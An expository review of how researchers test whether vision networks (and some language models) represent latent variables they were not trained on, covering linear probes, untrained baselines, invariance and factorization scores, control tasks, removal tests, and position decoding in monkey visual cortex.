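# Whether vision models learn variables they were not trained to predict

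## Latent variables, linear probes and the competing answers

An image depends on many things, including which object was in front of the camera, where it was, which way it faced, how the light fell and how heavily the camera compressed the file. Such properties of the scene or the imaging process are latent variables, which help determine the pixels but are not recorded in any single pixel. Computer-vision models often train on labels for only one or two of these variables, and researchers disagree about what happens to the others. A neural network that learns to predict one variable may come to represent the others, discard them, or merely pass on the information about them that was already available in the pixels.

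In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network, which passes an image through successive layers of small learned filters, to output a single number, the distance from the camera to an object. The 1.3 million training images came from ThreeDWorld, a 3D graphics engine, and each showed an object from one of 117 categories against a random background. The engine also supplied each object's horizontal and vertical position, its rotation about three axes and its category, but the distance network was not trained on any of these. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the true distance. This objective neither rewards nor penalises the network for telling one category from another.

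Distance is this network's target variable, the latent variable that its training labels specify. Category, position and rotation are non-target variables, which change the images but do not appear among the labels. Whether a variable is a target depends on the training task. Xie and colleagues trained other networks on the same images to output the category, and for those networks distance is a non-target variable. Lighting also varied, but the researchers did not record it for each image. The usual method for finding a variable inside a network needs the variable's true value for every test image, so it cannot be used to look for lighting here.

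### How a linear probe works

That method is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that a researcher fits to a trained network's activations to predict a chosen variable. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio made it a standard tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), they attached a separate classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points, which take readings without affecting what they measure. They mostly probed for the classes the network was trained on, but pointed out that the labels could equally be for any other factor.

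Xie and colleagues' procedure is typical. They froze the trained network and ran 2,000 new images through it. At a chosen layer they recorded the activations, the numbers that the layer's units output for each image. If a layer had more than 6,515 activations per image, they reduced them to that number by random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between data points. They then fitted a linear classifier to predict the category, or a ridge regression to predict a continuous variable such as horizontal position. They scored each probe by five-fold cross-validation, fitting it on four fifths of the images and testing it on the remaining fifth, then rotating until every fifth had served as the test set. Repeating this at successive layers shows how the variable's decodability, meaning how well a probe predicts it on held-out images, changes through the network.

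Ridge regression works as follows. Let X be the table of activations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let y hold the true values of the variable, with both centred on their means. The regression looks for a list of weights w, one per unit, that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The solution, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows, has an explicit form:

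w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is more than a refinement here. With 1,600 images to fit and 6,515 activations per image, the matrix XᵀX has no inverse, and many different sets of weights can fit the 1,600 images equally well while disagreeing about new ones. Adding λI restores the inverse and favours small weights.

Probes for continuous variables are usually scored by R², which the scikit-learn routine *Ridge* computes as one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared deviation from the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

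For a categorical variable, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of test images that the probe classifies correctly. Accuracy is only meaningful when compared with chance, the score achievable without looking at the activations. If the classes are equally common, chance is one divided by the number of classes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed for seven classes in one dataset and 23 in another, so chance was 14.3% in the first and 4.3% in the second. If some classes are more common than others, always guessing the most common one scores higher than this. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, used a probe to predict whether each small patch of a photograph contained an object boundary. About a third of patches did, so a probe that always predicted "no" would be right about two thirds of the time without detecting any boundaries. Sanghavi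 therefore reported average precision, which summarises how well the probe ranks boundary patches above the rest. Random ranking would score about a third.

A small neural network could extract more from the activations than a linear probe can. The reason to use a linear probe anyway is that a more flexible probe's success may reflect its own capacity to learn (Lee and Kondor, 2026, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*). Even with a linear probe, high accuracy shows only that the variable is available in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, cautions that high accuracy does not establish that the network uses the variable to reach its output.

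### Why a variable can become easier to read with depth

At first sight the deeper layers should always do worse. Each layer computes its output from the output of the layer before, and has no other access to the image. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then applies. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two successive layers and z is any latent variable,

I(z; h₂) ≤ I(z; h₁)

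where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No layer can add information about the scene. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes for the object class improved with depth almost without exception. In ResNet-50, a network trained on photographs in 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Part of that fall comes from the measurement, since they reduced each layer to one number per channel and the deeper layers have more channels. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six successive blocks with 1,024 channels each.

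A two-pixel image shows how a layer can make a variable linearly decodable without adding information about it. Suppose the pixels a and b are each 0 (dark) or 1 (bright), all four combinations are equally common, and the variable to decode is whether there is an edge, meaning that the pixels differ. A linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, scores an R² of 0 on the pixels, because an edge is just as likely when a is dark as when a is bright, and the same holds for b. Suppose the next layer has two units that compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), the most common kind of operation in vision networks. Their outputs add up to 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match, so a linear probe on this layer scores 1. The layer also loses information about average brightness, because two dark pixels and two bright pixels both produce the output (0, 0). A linear probe for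 average brightness scores 1 on the pixels but 0 on this layer.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) generalized this idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measuring information by how much it improves the predictions of a reader with limited computational resources. By this definition, computation can create information, much as decryption makes a message useful to people who could not have broken the code. When the reader can use only linear regression with a fixed amount of noise, the measure equals R² multiplied by the variance of the variable. A probe's R² therefore measures linearly usable information, which can rise or fall from one layer to the next.

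### Facilitation, invariance and carry-over

Suppose a probe on the distance network predicts the object's category well above chance. There are at least two possible explanations. A third possibility is that the probe would have scored even higher if the network had not been trained.

The first explanation, facilitation, is that the network came to represent category better because category varied in the training images, even though the labels did not include it. Representing shape might help the network estimate distance more accurately, because an object's apparent size depends on its shape and orientation as well as its distance.

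The opposite outcome is invariance, in which the representation does not change with the variable. A network that must give the same answer for a mug and a lamp at the same distance might do best with the same activations for both. Xie and colleagues presented their experiment as a test of these two hypotheses.

The remaining possibility is carry-over. A probe may be able to decode the category at a layer only because the pixels contain it and the architecture preserves it, in which case training would contribute little.

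Facilitation and carry-over both predict that a probe will score above chance, so comparing its score with chance can't distinguish them. Testing for carry-over requires an untrained baseline, which measures how well the same variable can be decoded from the same architecture with random weights. This baseline can be high. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, and its random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a general reason. If a set of random nonlinear functions of an image is large enough, some weighted sum of them will be a good approximation to almost any smoothly varying property. In the paper's simulation with two latent variables, about a hundred random units were enough for near-perfect decoding.

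Hermann and Lampinen call a variable enhanced when training makes it more decodable than it was in the untrained model, and suppressed when training makes it less decodable. A suppressed variable may still be decodable well above chance.

Researchers who want to credit training with a variable's decodability should tune the probes for the trained and random networks separately. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a large vision model pretrained without labels, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. The pretrained model reached an R² of 0.88, and the same network with random weights reached 0.33. But they had used one fixed ridge penalty for both. The random network's activations vary less, so its probe needs larger weights and incurs a larger penalty. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's score rose to 0.66, and the pretrained model's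 was still about 1.4 times as high.

A network can score above the untrained baseline without facilitation, because any training on images may produce detectors for outlines and textures. Those could help a probe separate categories even if the network had trained on only one. Isolating the effect of variation requires a variability ablation, in which researchers train a comparison network on data where the non-target variable is constant or nearly so and change as little else as possible. Xie and colleagues made one training set with the usual number of images but only one object category. For position, they made another in which the camera always pointed at the object's centre. They then probed the ordinary and comparison networks on the same test images, in which everything varied. Variation in the non-target variable has helped if the probe decodes the target better from the ordinary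 network than from the comparison network. If it decodes the target worse, the variation has pushed the network toward invariance.

The three answers therefore predict different patterns in the decodability of a non-target variable:

| Answer | Compared with chance | Compared with the untrained baseline | Full compared with reduced variation in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Above | Usually above | Higher with full variation |
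| Invariance | At or near chance if complete | Below, if the baseline was above chance | Lower with full variation |
| Carry-over | Above | About equal | About equal |

Real results may not fit one row. If a probe scores above the untrained baseline but its score does not depend on the variation, training helped for some other reason. The row for invariance lists only what a probe would detect. In the two-pixel image, a linear probe for the edge scored 0 even though the pixels completely determined the edge. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation ignores a variable, and stronger claims need other measures.

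The answer can also differ between layers of the same network. Sanghavi probed a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them together, which had been trained only to classify photographs. At the fifth of its twelve layers, the average precision for object boundaries was 0.83, against 0.60 for the same architecture with random weights. By the last layer, the figures were 0.62 and 0.59. Probing for boundaries only at the last layer would therefore have missed most of the effect of training. The results for scene depth were similar. The probe's average error was about 0.88 metres at the eighth layer and 0.99 metres at the last, where the random network's was 1.09. Sanghavi ran no variability ablation, so these results cannot distinguish facilitation from a general benefit of training. Xie and colleagues did run one, and their results could also change from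 layer to layer. When the target was category and the non-target variable was position, they found facilitation in the intermediate layers and invariance in the last two.

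## What shows that a representation is invariant to a variable

Researchers use the word "invariance" for at least four different findings. For a layer of a network that classifies objects, the strongest finding about an object's position would be that the layer's activations contain no information about it, so no method could recover it. A weaker finding is that no linear probe can recover it. A third is that position accounts for only a small share of the variance in the activations. A fourth is that the network outputs the same category wherever the object appears, regardless of how position affects the activations.

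If a layer contains no information about position, then linear probes for position fail, position contributes no variance to the activations, and it cannot affect the output through them. But none of these three findings implies that the information is absent, and a representation can be invariant in one of these senses and far from invariant in another.

The claim that a variable is absent from a representation is hard to establish, and for much of a vision network it is false. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the activations that a photograph produced at one layer, then searched for an image whose activations matched the noisy ones. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the images they recovered from the lower and middle layers correlated with the original photographs at 0.9 or better, even when the noisy activations correlated with the original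 activations at only 0.3. They found similar patterns in the lower and middle layers of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, and in the lower layers of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions. A reconstruction this accurate shows where the object is in the photograph, so a probe that fails to find position at such a layer has missed information that the layer contains.

### Invariance and factorization as shares of variance

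Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, defined invariance by variance. They took 100 base scenes and made ten versions of each in which only one variable changed, such as the background or the object's pose. Applied to position, their measure works as follows. V(p) is the variance of a unit's activation across the ten versions of a scene, summed over all units and averaged over the 100 scenes. V(all) is the total variance across all the images. Then

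invariance = 1 − V(p) / V(all)

A score of 1 means that changing the position does not change the activations at all. Lindsey and Issa apply the term "invariance" only to the representation, and distinguish it from invariance in behaviour.

They contrast invariance with factorization, in which the representation keeps the variable but confines it to directions that other variables do not use. To find those other directions, they average the activations over the ten versions of each scene, which removes most of the effect of position. They run a principal components analysis on the averages and keep the leading components that together hold 90% of the variance. V(p | other) is the part of the position variance that falls inside this subspace, and

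factorization = 1 − V(p | other) / V(p)

The 90% threshold is arbitrary, so they also give a version without one. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations when only position varies, and D is the covariance matrix when everything else does, this version is

factorization = 1 − tr(CD) / √(tr(C²) · tr(D²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Factorization matters to whatever has to read the representation. In a simulation with two binary variables, Lindsey and Issa turned the directions for the two variables towards each other and added noise. A linear classifier with few training examples became less accurate as the directions came closer together. High scores need a baseline, though, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

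### Two small representations

A small example shows how far these measures can differ from a probe's score. Suppose category c is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and position p is independent of c and uniformly distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Representation A has two units, with activations 3c and 0.5p. Representation B has one unit, with activation 3c + 0.5p. Each unit's activation also includes random noise with variance 0.01.

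In both representations category contributes a variance of 3² = 9 and position contributes 0.5² = 0.25. Leaving out the noise, invariance to position is therefore the same in both:

1 − 0.25 / 9.25 = 0.97

Factorization separates A and B completely. In A, the other-variable subspace is the first unit, whose activity does not depend on position, so factorization is 1 − 0/0.25 = 1. In B, there is only one direction, so all the position variance lies in the subspace and factorization is 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0. The covariance version gives the same values.

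For a linear probe that reads a single unit, R² is the squared covariance of the unit with the variable, divided by the product of their variances. The covariance with position is 0.5 for both the second unit of A and the only unit of B. The probe's R² is 0.25/0.26 = 0.96 in A and 0.25/9.26 = 0.03 in B.

Yet B contains almost exactly as much information about position as A does. Position never moves the unit by more than 0.87, so the activation always lies near +3 or −3, and its sign gives the category. A nonlinear probe can subtract 3 or −3 depending on the sign, then double the remainder to recover position with an error variance of 0.04, an R² of 0.96.

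| | A: units 3c and 0.5p | B: one unit, 3c + 0.5p |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance to position | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Factorization of position | 1 | 0 |
| R², linear probe | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| R², quadratic probe | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| R², cubic probe | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| R², probe that first uses the sign | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A linear probe can also fail to detect a variable that affects the representation. If a single unit computes c × p, the product of category and position, a linear probe for position scores 0 because the sign of the relationship between position and the unit's output flips with the category. But position changes the output as much as anything does, so the unit's invariance score for position is also 0.

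The invariance score also depends on the test images. If the objects in the test set ranged over twice the distance, position would contribute a variance of 1 and the score would fall from 0.97 to 0.90, with no change to the network. Scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies varied the same things by similar amounts.

In large vision models, too, a variable can be decodable yet explain little of the variance in the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues used a linear probe to decode the positions of drawn people and animals from DINOv3, with an R² of 0.88. When they ran the regression in reverse, predicting the activations from the positions, the positions explained only 18% of the variance, compared with 2% in the network with random weights. Some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because twelve position variables can account for at most twelve directions. In one of the two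 drawing styles, the twelve largest directions held 61% of the variance, and the positions explained about a third of that.

They also compared DINOv3 models of different sizes. The probe's R² for predicting position rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while the share of variance that position explained fell from 0.257 to 0.169. The largest model is therefore the most invariant to position by the variance measure but the least invariant by the probe.

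None of these numbers determines how position affects the output, because that depends on the next layer. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) sets out the algebra for a network's last layer, which multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W. Any component of h that W maps to zero has no effect on the prediction. If the last layer gives the two units of A the weights 1 and 0, position is decodable at 0.96 but has no effect on the output. With the weights 1 and 10, the output is 3c + 5p, and position contributes a variance of 25 against category's 9. The representation and its invariance score are the same in both cases. In B, a classifier that uses the sign of the unit will name the right category almost every time, even though position and category share the only direction.

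### What a failed probe can show

A linear probe fails on representation B because of how B encodes position. A probe can also fail on A, even though its encoding is as simple as possible.

One cause is too few images. Suppose A had another thousand units that varied for unrelated reasons, and the researcher fitted an ordinary regression with no penalty. The R² on new images would be about 0.90 with 1,600 training images and about 0.56 with 1,100. With 1,040, the probe would do worse than guessing the mean, because it would have fitted chance patterns in the unrelated units.

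A ridge penalty protects against this, but it also lowers the R² for variables that low-variance units encode, as it did for the untrained DINOv3. In the original two-unit A, with 1,600 images and λ = 1,000, the R² for position drops from 0.96 to 0.48. Multiplying the position unit by six restores it to 0.96, although this adds no information. The score of a penalized linear probe therefore depends partly on the variance of the units. Choosing λ by cross-validation mostly fixes this.

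The result also depends on which images the probe is fitted to. A linear probe fitted to all the images in B scores 0.03, but one fitted only to images with c = +1 scores 0.96, because category is then constant. For methods that delete information, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly distinguishes a guarantee that holds over the whole dataset from one that holds within each class of the task. A report that position is not linearly decodable should therefore specify whether category varied across the images.

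Some recent studies have followed up a failed linear probe with a more flexible one. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that linear probes on DINOv3 made larger errors for intense physical conditions than for moderate ones. The gap remained with a two-layer neural network and with a small transformer, so the linear form of the probe was not the cause. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed CLIP's text encoder for the spatial relations that captions describe. A small neural network extracted more than a linear probe in the early layers, but this advantage was gone by the tenth layer. On sparse word counts, the neural network did worse than the linear probe. A flexible probe has more parameters to fit with the same examples, so its failure is no more conclusive than a linear probe's unless the researcher has shown that it had enough data.

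When a probe fails to decode position from a layer, a good check is to train the same kind of probe on an earlier layer, with the same number of images and the same tuning. If that probe succeeds, the failure is probably due to the later layer. Even then, the result supports only the claim that probes of that kind cannot decode position there.

### Control tasks and the choice of probe

When a probe has more capacity, its failure to predict a variable is more informative, but its success is less so. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the second effect. They probed ELMo, a language model, for the part of speech of each word in a sentence, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with these tags,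 so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

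The larger neural network was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. ELMo's first layer beat its second on part-of-speech accuracy, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the linear probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

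The design needs something that recurs across examples and can carry a random label. For images, a researcher could assign a random category to each 3D model. A probe that predicted these categories well would be recognising individual 3D models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labelled positions in a language model's chain of reasoning at random, rather than vocabulary items, to check that its probes were detecting more than a state's position in the chain. It also shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes beat this control.

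Critics have questioned what a control score measures. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that other evidence suggested was highly selective, but it scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes the control task easier, and Hewitt and Liang's own comparison of layers also suggests this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning for selectivity by measuring how briefly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message is longer if the probe has to memorise the labels.

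The case for nonlinear probes has grown stronger since. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which nonlinear probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. Lee and Kondor added a theoretical argument. Two networks with identical outputs can differ in their final activations by any invertible linear change of coordinates plus a shift, so a sensible family of probes should find the same things in both. They proved that any such family with a finite number of parameters consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer them to probes of higher degree. On a task that required comparing two words in a sentence, degree-two probes beat linear ones by 17 to 20 points on a 100-point ranking score.

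The number of coefficients in a polynomial probe grows quickly with its degree. Representation B needs degree three, and a full cubic probe on a layer of 768 units would have about 76 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor used restricted polynomials for this reason, but a restricted probe can still miss information that only the omitted terms would detect.

Much of the dispute goes away once the claim is stated precisely. A linear probe is by definition the right test of whether a variable is linearly decodable. It is far too weak to show that the information is absent, and for that claim the researcher should use the most flexible probe the data can support. Control tasks and untrained baselines guard against false successes, but they do not make a probe's failure more conclusive.

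### Decodable does not mean used

A probe's success does not by itself show that the network learned the variable because its task required it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this inference with what amounts to a variability ablation for language. It trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, then probed the sentence representations for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

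For each property they built a training set in which it never varied. In one, for example, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, which left 69,652 training pairs out of 392,702. Tense could not help a network to tell the answers apart in this set. For comparison they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the ordinary data. One of the networks, which averages the states of a recurrent network over the sentence, gave these probe accuracies, where chance is 50%:

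| Property and initial word vectors | Ordinary data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, pretrained vectors | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject number, pretrained vectors | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Tense, random vectors | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number, random vectors | 68.5% | 69.1% |

For all four network designs and all three properties, holding the property constant lowered the probe's score by at most 2.7 points. Variation in the property therefore did little to make the networks represent it, and it did not make them discard it. Much of the decodability came from the pretrained word vectors, which already encoded the property. The probes still beat chance when the word vectors were initialized randomly. None of these comparisons included an encoder with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the remaining decodability was carried over from the input.

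Researchers can't be entirely sure what a task on real sentences requires, so Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task. The network read two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter, a or b. The researchers inserted the letter c later in some strings and probed for its presence. In one dataset, they inserted c at random. In another, c appeared in every first string that began with a. In a third, it appeared in every string that began with a, whether first or second, which made it a partial clue to the answer. In the last, both strings contained c exactly when the answer was yes, so c alone determined the answer. The network never needed c, because the first letters were always enough.

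All four networks reached 100% accuracy on the task. The probe decoded c with 90.3% accuracy when it was random noise, 93.6% when it depended only on the first string, 91.1% when it was a partial clue and 100% when it was a complete one. Even when c was useless for the task, the probe did far better than the 50.2% expected from guessing. In networks with fewer units, c was harder to decode but accuracy on the task did not fall, which suggests that useless information survives partly because the networks have spare capacity.

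The network was also trained to remove information about c. During training, a second classifier learned to detect c while the network's weights were updated to make that classifier fail. In one run on the random-noise data, this adversary ended at 47.8% accuracy, no better than guessing. A new probe on the same network then detected c with 95.3% accuracy, so the adversary's failure did not show that the network was invariant to c.

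The language experiments concern whole networks, but within a network, a variable may be decodable in one place and have its effect in another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer trained to count up to ten black shapes. They used activation patching, which copies activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checks whether the output changes. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from the patches that contained shapes, but swapping those patches' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, yet swapping their activations could change the answer from one to two. The pattern held across 20 sets of images, though all in a single network. That network was trained to predict count, so even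 a target variable can be decodable in places where it no longer affects the output.

Language models provide similar cases. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's level of expertise was most decodable at layer 8, but changing it there did not affect the output. It began to affect the output only near layer 36.

### Removing the variable

A researcher can test whether a network uses a variable by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the network performs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this test for language models and found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property to predict words. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) sets out the test as a sequence of checks. A probe first confirms that the property is decodable. Removing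 the property should then reduce performance more than removing the same number of random directions, and giving the correct labels back to the model should restore most of its performance.

Everything depends on how the researcher removes the property. The original method, which *Null It Out* (2020) describes, fits a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats, because a new classifier can usually find another direction that works. Each round risks deleting something else. Mean projection makes only one deletion per class, along the line between the average activation of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE computes the smallest change, in mean squared terms, that leaves a linear probe nothing to find. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used all three to remove grammatical relations from BERT, a language model that predicted words with 94.1% accuracy beforehand:

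| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy without grammatical relations | Accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated classifiers | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Deleting grammatical relations with the iterated classifiers reduced BERT's accuracy to 8.7%, but random deletions reduced it even further, so the drop doesn't show that BERT depends on those relations. Mean projection and LEACE gave a smaller but credible effect. Restoring the labels brought accuracy up to about 97% after either of these two methods, but only to 87% after the iterated classifiers, which had evidently destroyed other information as well.

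A removal test must remove the property completely and leave everything else intact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes both requirements from earlier work. They are easy to meet in representation A, where deleting the second unit removes position and leaves category alone. In B they conflict, because a linear method can hide position from a linear probe only by replacing the unit with a constant, which deletes category too. The classifier would then fail, and a careless researcher would conclude that it had been using position. A variant described in *LEACE* (2023) avoids this problem if the true position of every image is known. It subtracts the part of the activation that a regression on position predicts, which in B turns 3c + 0.5p into 3c. Factorization therefore affects how far one can trust a removal test, as well as how easily a probe can read the variable.

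A removal test can show no effect on accuracy even when the model uses the variable. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) removed the directions representing the nesting depth of brackets from small transformers. A probe's estimates had correlated with the true depth at 0.67, but accuracy on the harder tests did not drop at all after the removal. Other interventions showed that the same directions helped to steer attention in the first layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that removal tests whether the model needs the information, while activation patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

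### Matching the evidence to the claim

The most direct test of the claim about output is to change position in the image, keep everything else the same, and check whether the predicted category changes. This test does not involve the activations. Researchers have examined how camera and compression settings affect output, and how editing representations of number affects it.

The best evidence that a representation contains no information about position is a demonstration that images which differ only in position produce identical activations. In the previous section's two-pixel image, two dark pixels and two bright ones both gave the output (0, 0), so no probe could tell them apart. Nearly identical activations are not enough, because position makes only a small difference to the activations in A. Most experiments on vision networks, including Xie and colleagues', rely on linear probes,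 so reports of invariance are usually based on a fall in linear decodability.

| Claim about position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer contains no information about it | Identical activations for images that differ only in position, with position independent of everything else | Any probe that beats chance on new images; a reconstruction that puts the object in the right place |
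| It is not linearly decodable | A tuned linear probe at chance, when the same procedure succeeds at another layer | A linear probe above chance on new images |
| It accounts for little of the variance | An invariance score near 1, given the range over which each variable varied | A low invariance score on the same images |
| It does not affect the output | The same output when only position changes in the image | A changed output; a selective removal that does more harm than random removals |

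## Object position and pose in monkey visual cortex and object-recognition networks

The ventral visual stream is the brain pathway most closely associated with recognizing objects. In monkeys, it runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A neuron in V1 responds only to a small patch of the visual field. Further along the stream, each neuron combines signals from many neurons in earlier areas, so it responds to a larger patch.

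This arrangement suggested a simple theory of recognition. If a neuron fires whenever any of a group of earlier neurons detects a certain shape, it will respond to that shape anywhere in the area the group covers, but its firing will not indicate where the shape was. After several such stages, IT should represent what an object is but not where it is. *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) describes the resulting prediction that tolerance to changes in position should rise along the stream while sensitivity to position falls. Position and size would then be easier to read from earlier areas, or from the dorsal stream, a separate pathway associated with guiding action. *Rotation Equivariance in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) describes the general form of the theory, in which the representations behind recognition stay the same under any change that preserves the object's identity.

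Some evidence already counted against the theory. DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) found that neurons in the front part of IT can be sensitive to an object's position. To reconcile this with earlier studies, they suggested that the sensitivity might depend on the object's size, or that nearby distractors or long experience with objects at fixed positions might sharpen it. But this evidence is fairly weak, because position could still be much easier to decode from V4 than from IT. The theory depends on whether position becomes harder to decode, stays about the same, or becomes easier too as category becomes easier to decode along the stream.

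### Decoding fourteen other properties from V4 and IT

Hong, Yamins, Majaj and DiCarlo measured the trend in 2016. Their monkeys viewed 5,760 images, each showing one of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, such as boats, chairs and faces. The researchers placed each object on a randomly chosen photograph, so the background gave no clue to the category. Position, size and pose varied little in 640 of the images, moderately in 2,560 and widely in the other 2,560. Yamins (2017) describes the recordings in *Using Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Deep Neural Networks to Uncover Principles of Brain Representation*. Electrode arrays measured activity at 296 sites across V4 and IT. For each site and image, the researchers counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, then averaged the counts over 25 to 50 repeats.

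The decoders were linear probes applied to recording sites instead of a network's units, and the researchers scored them on held-out images. Two of the sixteen properties were the object's category and its identity within the category. The other fourteen were horizontal and vertical position, several measures of size and outline, and rotation about three axes. These were "category-orthogonal", meaning they could change without changing the category. For comparison, the researchers also decoded all sixteen properties from the raw pixels and from a simple model of V1.

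Decoding worked better from IT than from V4 or the V1 model for all sixteen properties, and better from V4 than from the V1 model for most of them. Position therefore became easier to decode along the same part of the stream where category did, which is the opposite of what the pooling theory predicts.

The ranking depended on the images, however. For gratings (patches of parallel stripes) on a plain gray background, the V1 model gave better estimates of position and orientation than V4 or IT. This is probably because any strong response on a plain background marks the location of the patch, so a weighted sum of local detectors is enough to find it. In a cluttered photograph, the background activates local detectors across the image, so a decoder can find the object only if earlier processing has distinguished it from its surroundings.

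The researchers also gave people the same tasks and estimated how many recording sites a linear decoder would need to do as well. Yamins gives these estimates for IT:

| Property | IT sites needed to match people |
|---|---|
| Category | 773 |
| Identity within the category | 496 |
| Horizontal position | 1,414 |
| Vertical position | 918 |
| Three-dimensional scale | 401 |
| Aspect ratio | 163 |
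| Rotation, depending on the axis | 369 to 1,932 |

The fourteen tasks required about 700 sites on average, with fewer for scale and aspect ratio than for category. With V4, some properties would have required between about a thousand and several million sites, and others more than ten billion.

Most of these figures are extrapolations, since the arrays had only 296 sites in total. The researchers assumed that performance grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of sites, which makes the estimates very sensitive to the fitted slope. If the true slope were 10% lower, an estimate of 700 sites would become about 1,450, and an estimate of one million would become 4.6 million. Errors of that size would not close the gap between IT and V4, but they could change the order of the properties within IT. One of the rotation estimates is 1,932 ± 1,061 sites.

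### A network trained only to categorize

There is no way to tell which variables are targets in a monkey. Monkeys look at things, reach for them and climb on them, so IT might represent position because the animal needs it. Hong and colleagues ran the same tests on a network trained only on category labels, for which position was not a target.

The researchers trained a convolutional network to categorize photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, after removing the categories that appeared in the images shown to the monkeys. At successive points in training, they fitted linear decoders to the network's activations on the monkeys' images. As the network got better at categorizing, the decoders also estimated horizontal position more accurately from its top hidden layer. Yamins calls this unexpected, because the training was meant to make the network invariant to position. The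 researchers saw the same relationship for the other properties they measured, including scale and rotation.

Position became easier to decode at each successive layer of the six-layer network, and so did every other visual property that the researchers could measure in the test images.

The comparison over training is more useful than the comparison across layers for judging whether networks learn non-target variables. A rise with depth could come partly from the architecture, since even random layers can make a variable easier to decode. Carry-over cannot explain a rise during training, because only the weights changed and the architecture and test images stayed the same. In Hermann and Lampinen's terms, training to categorize enhanced position.

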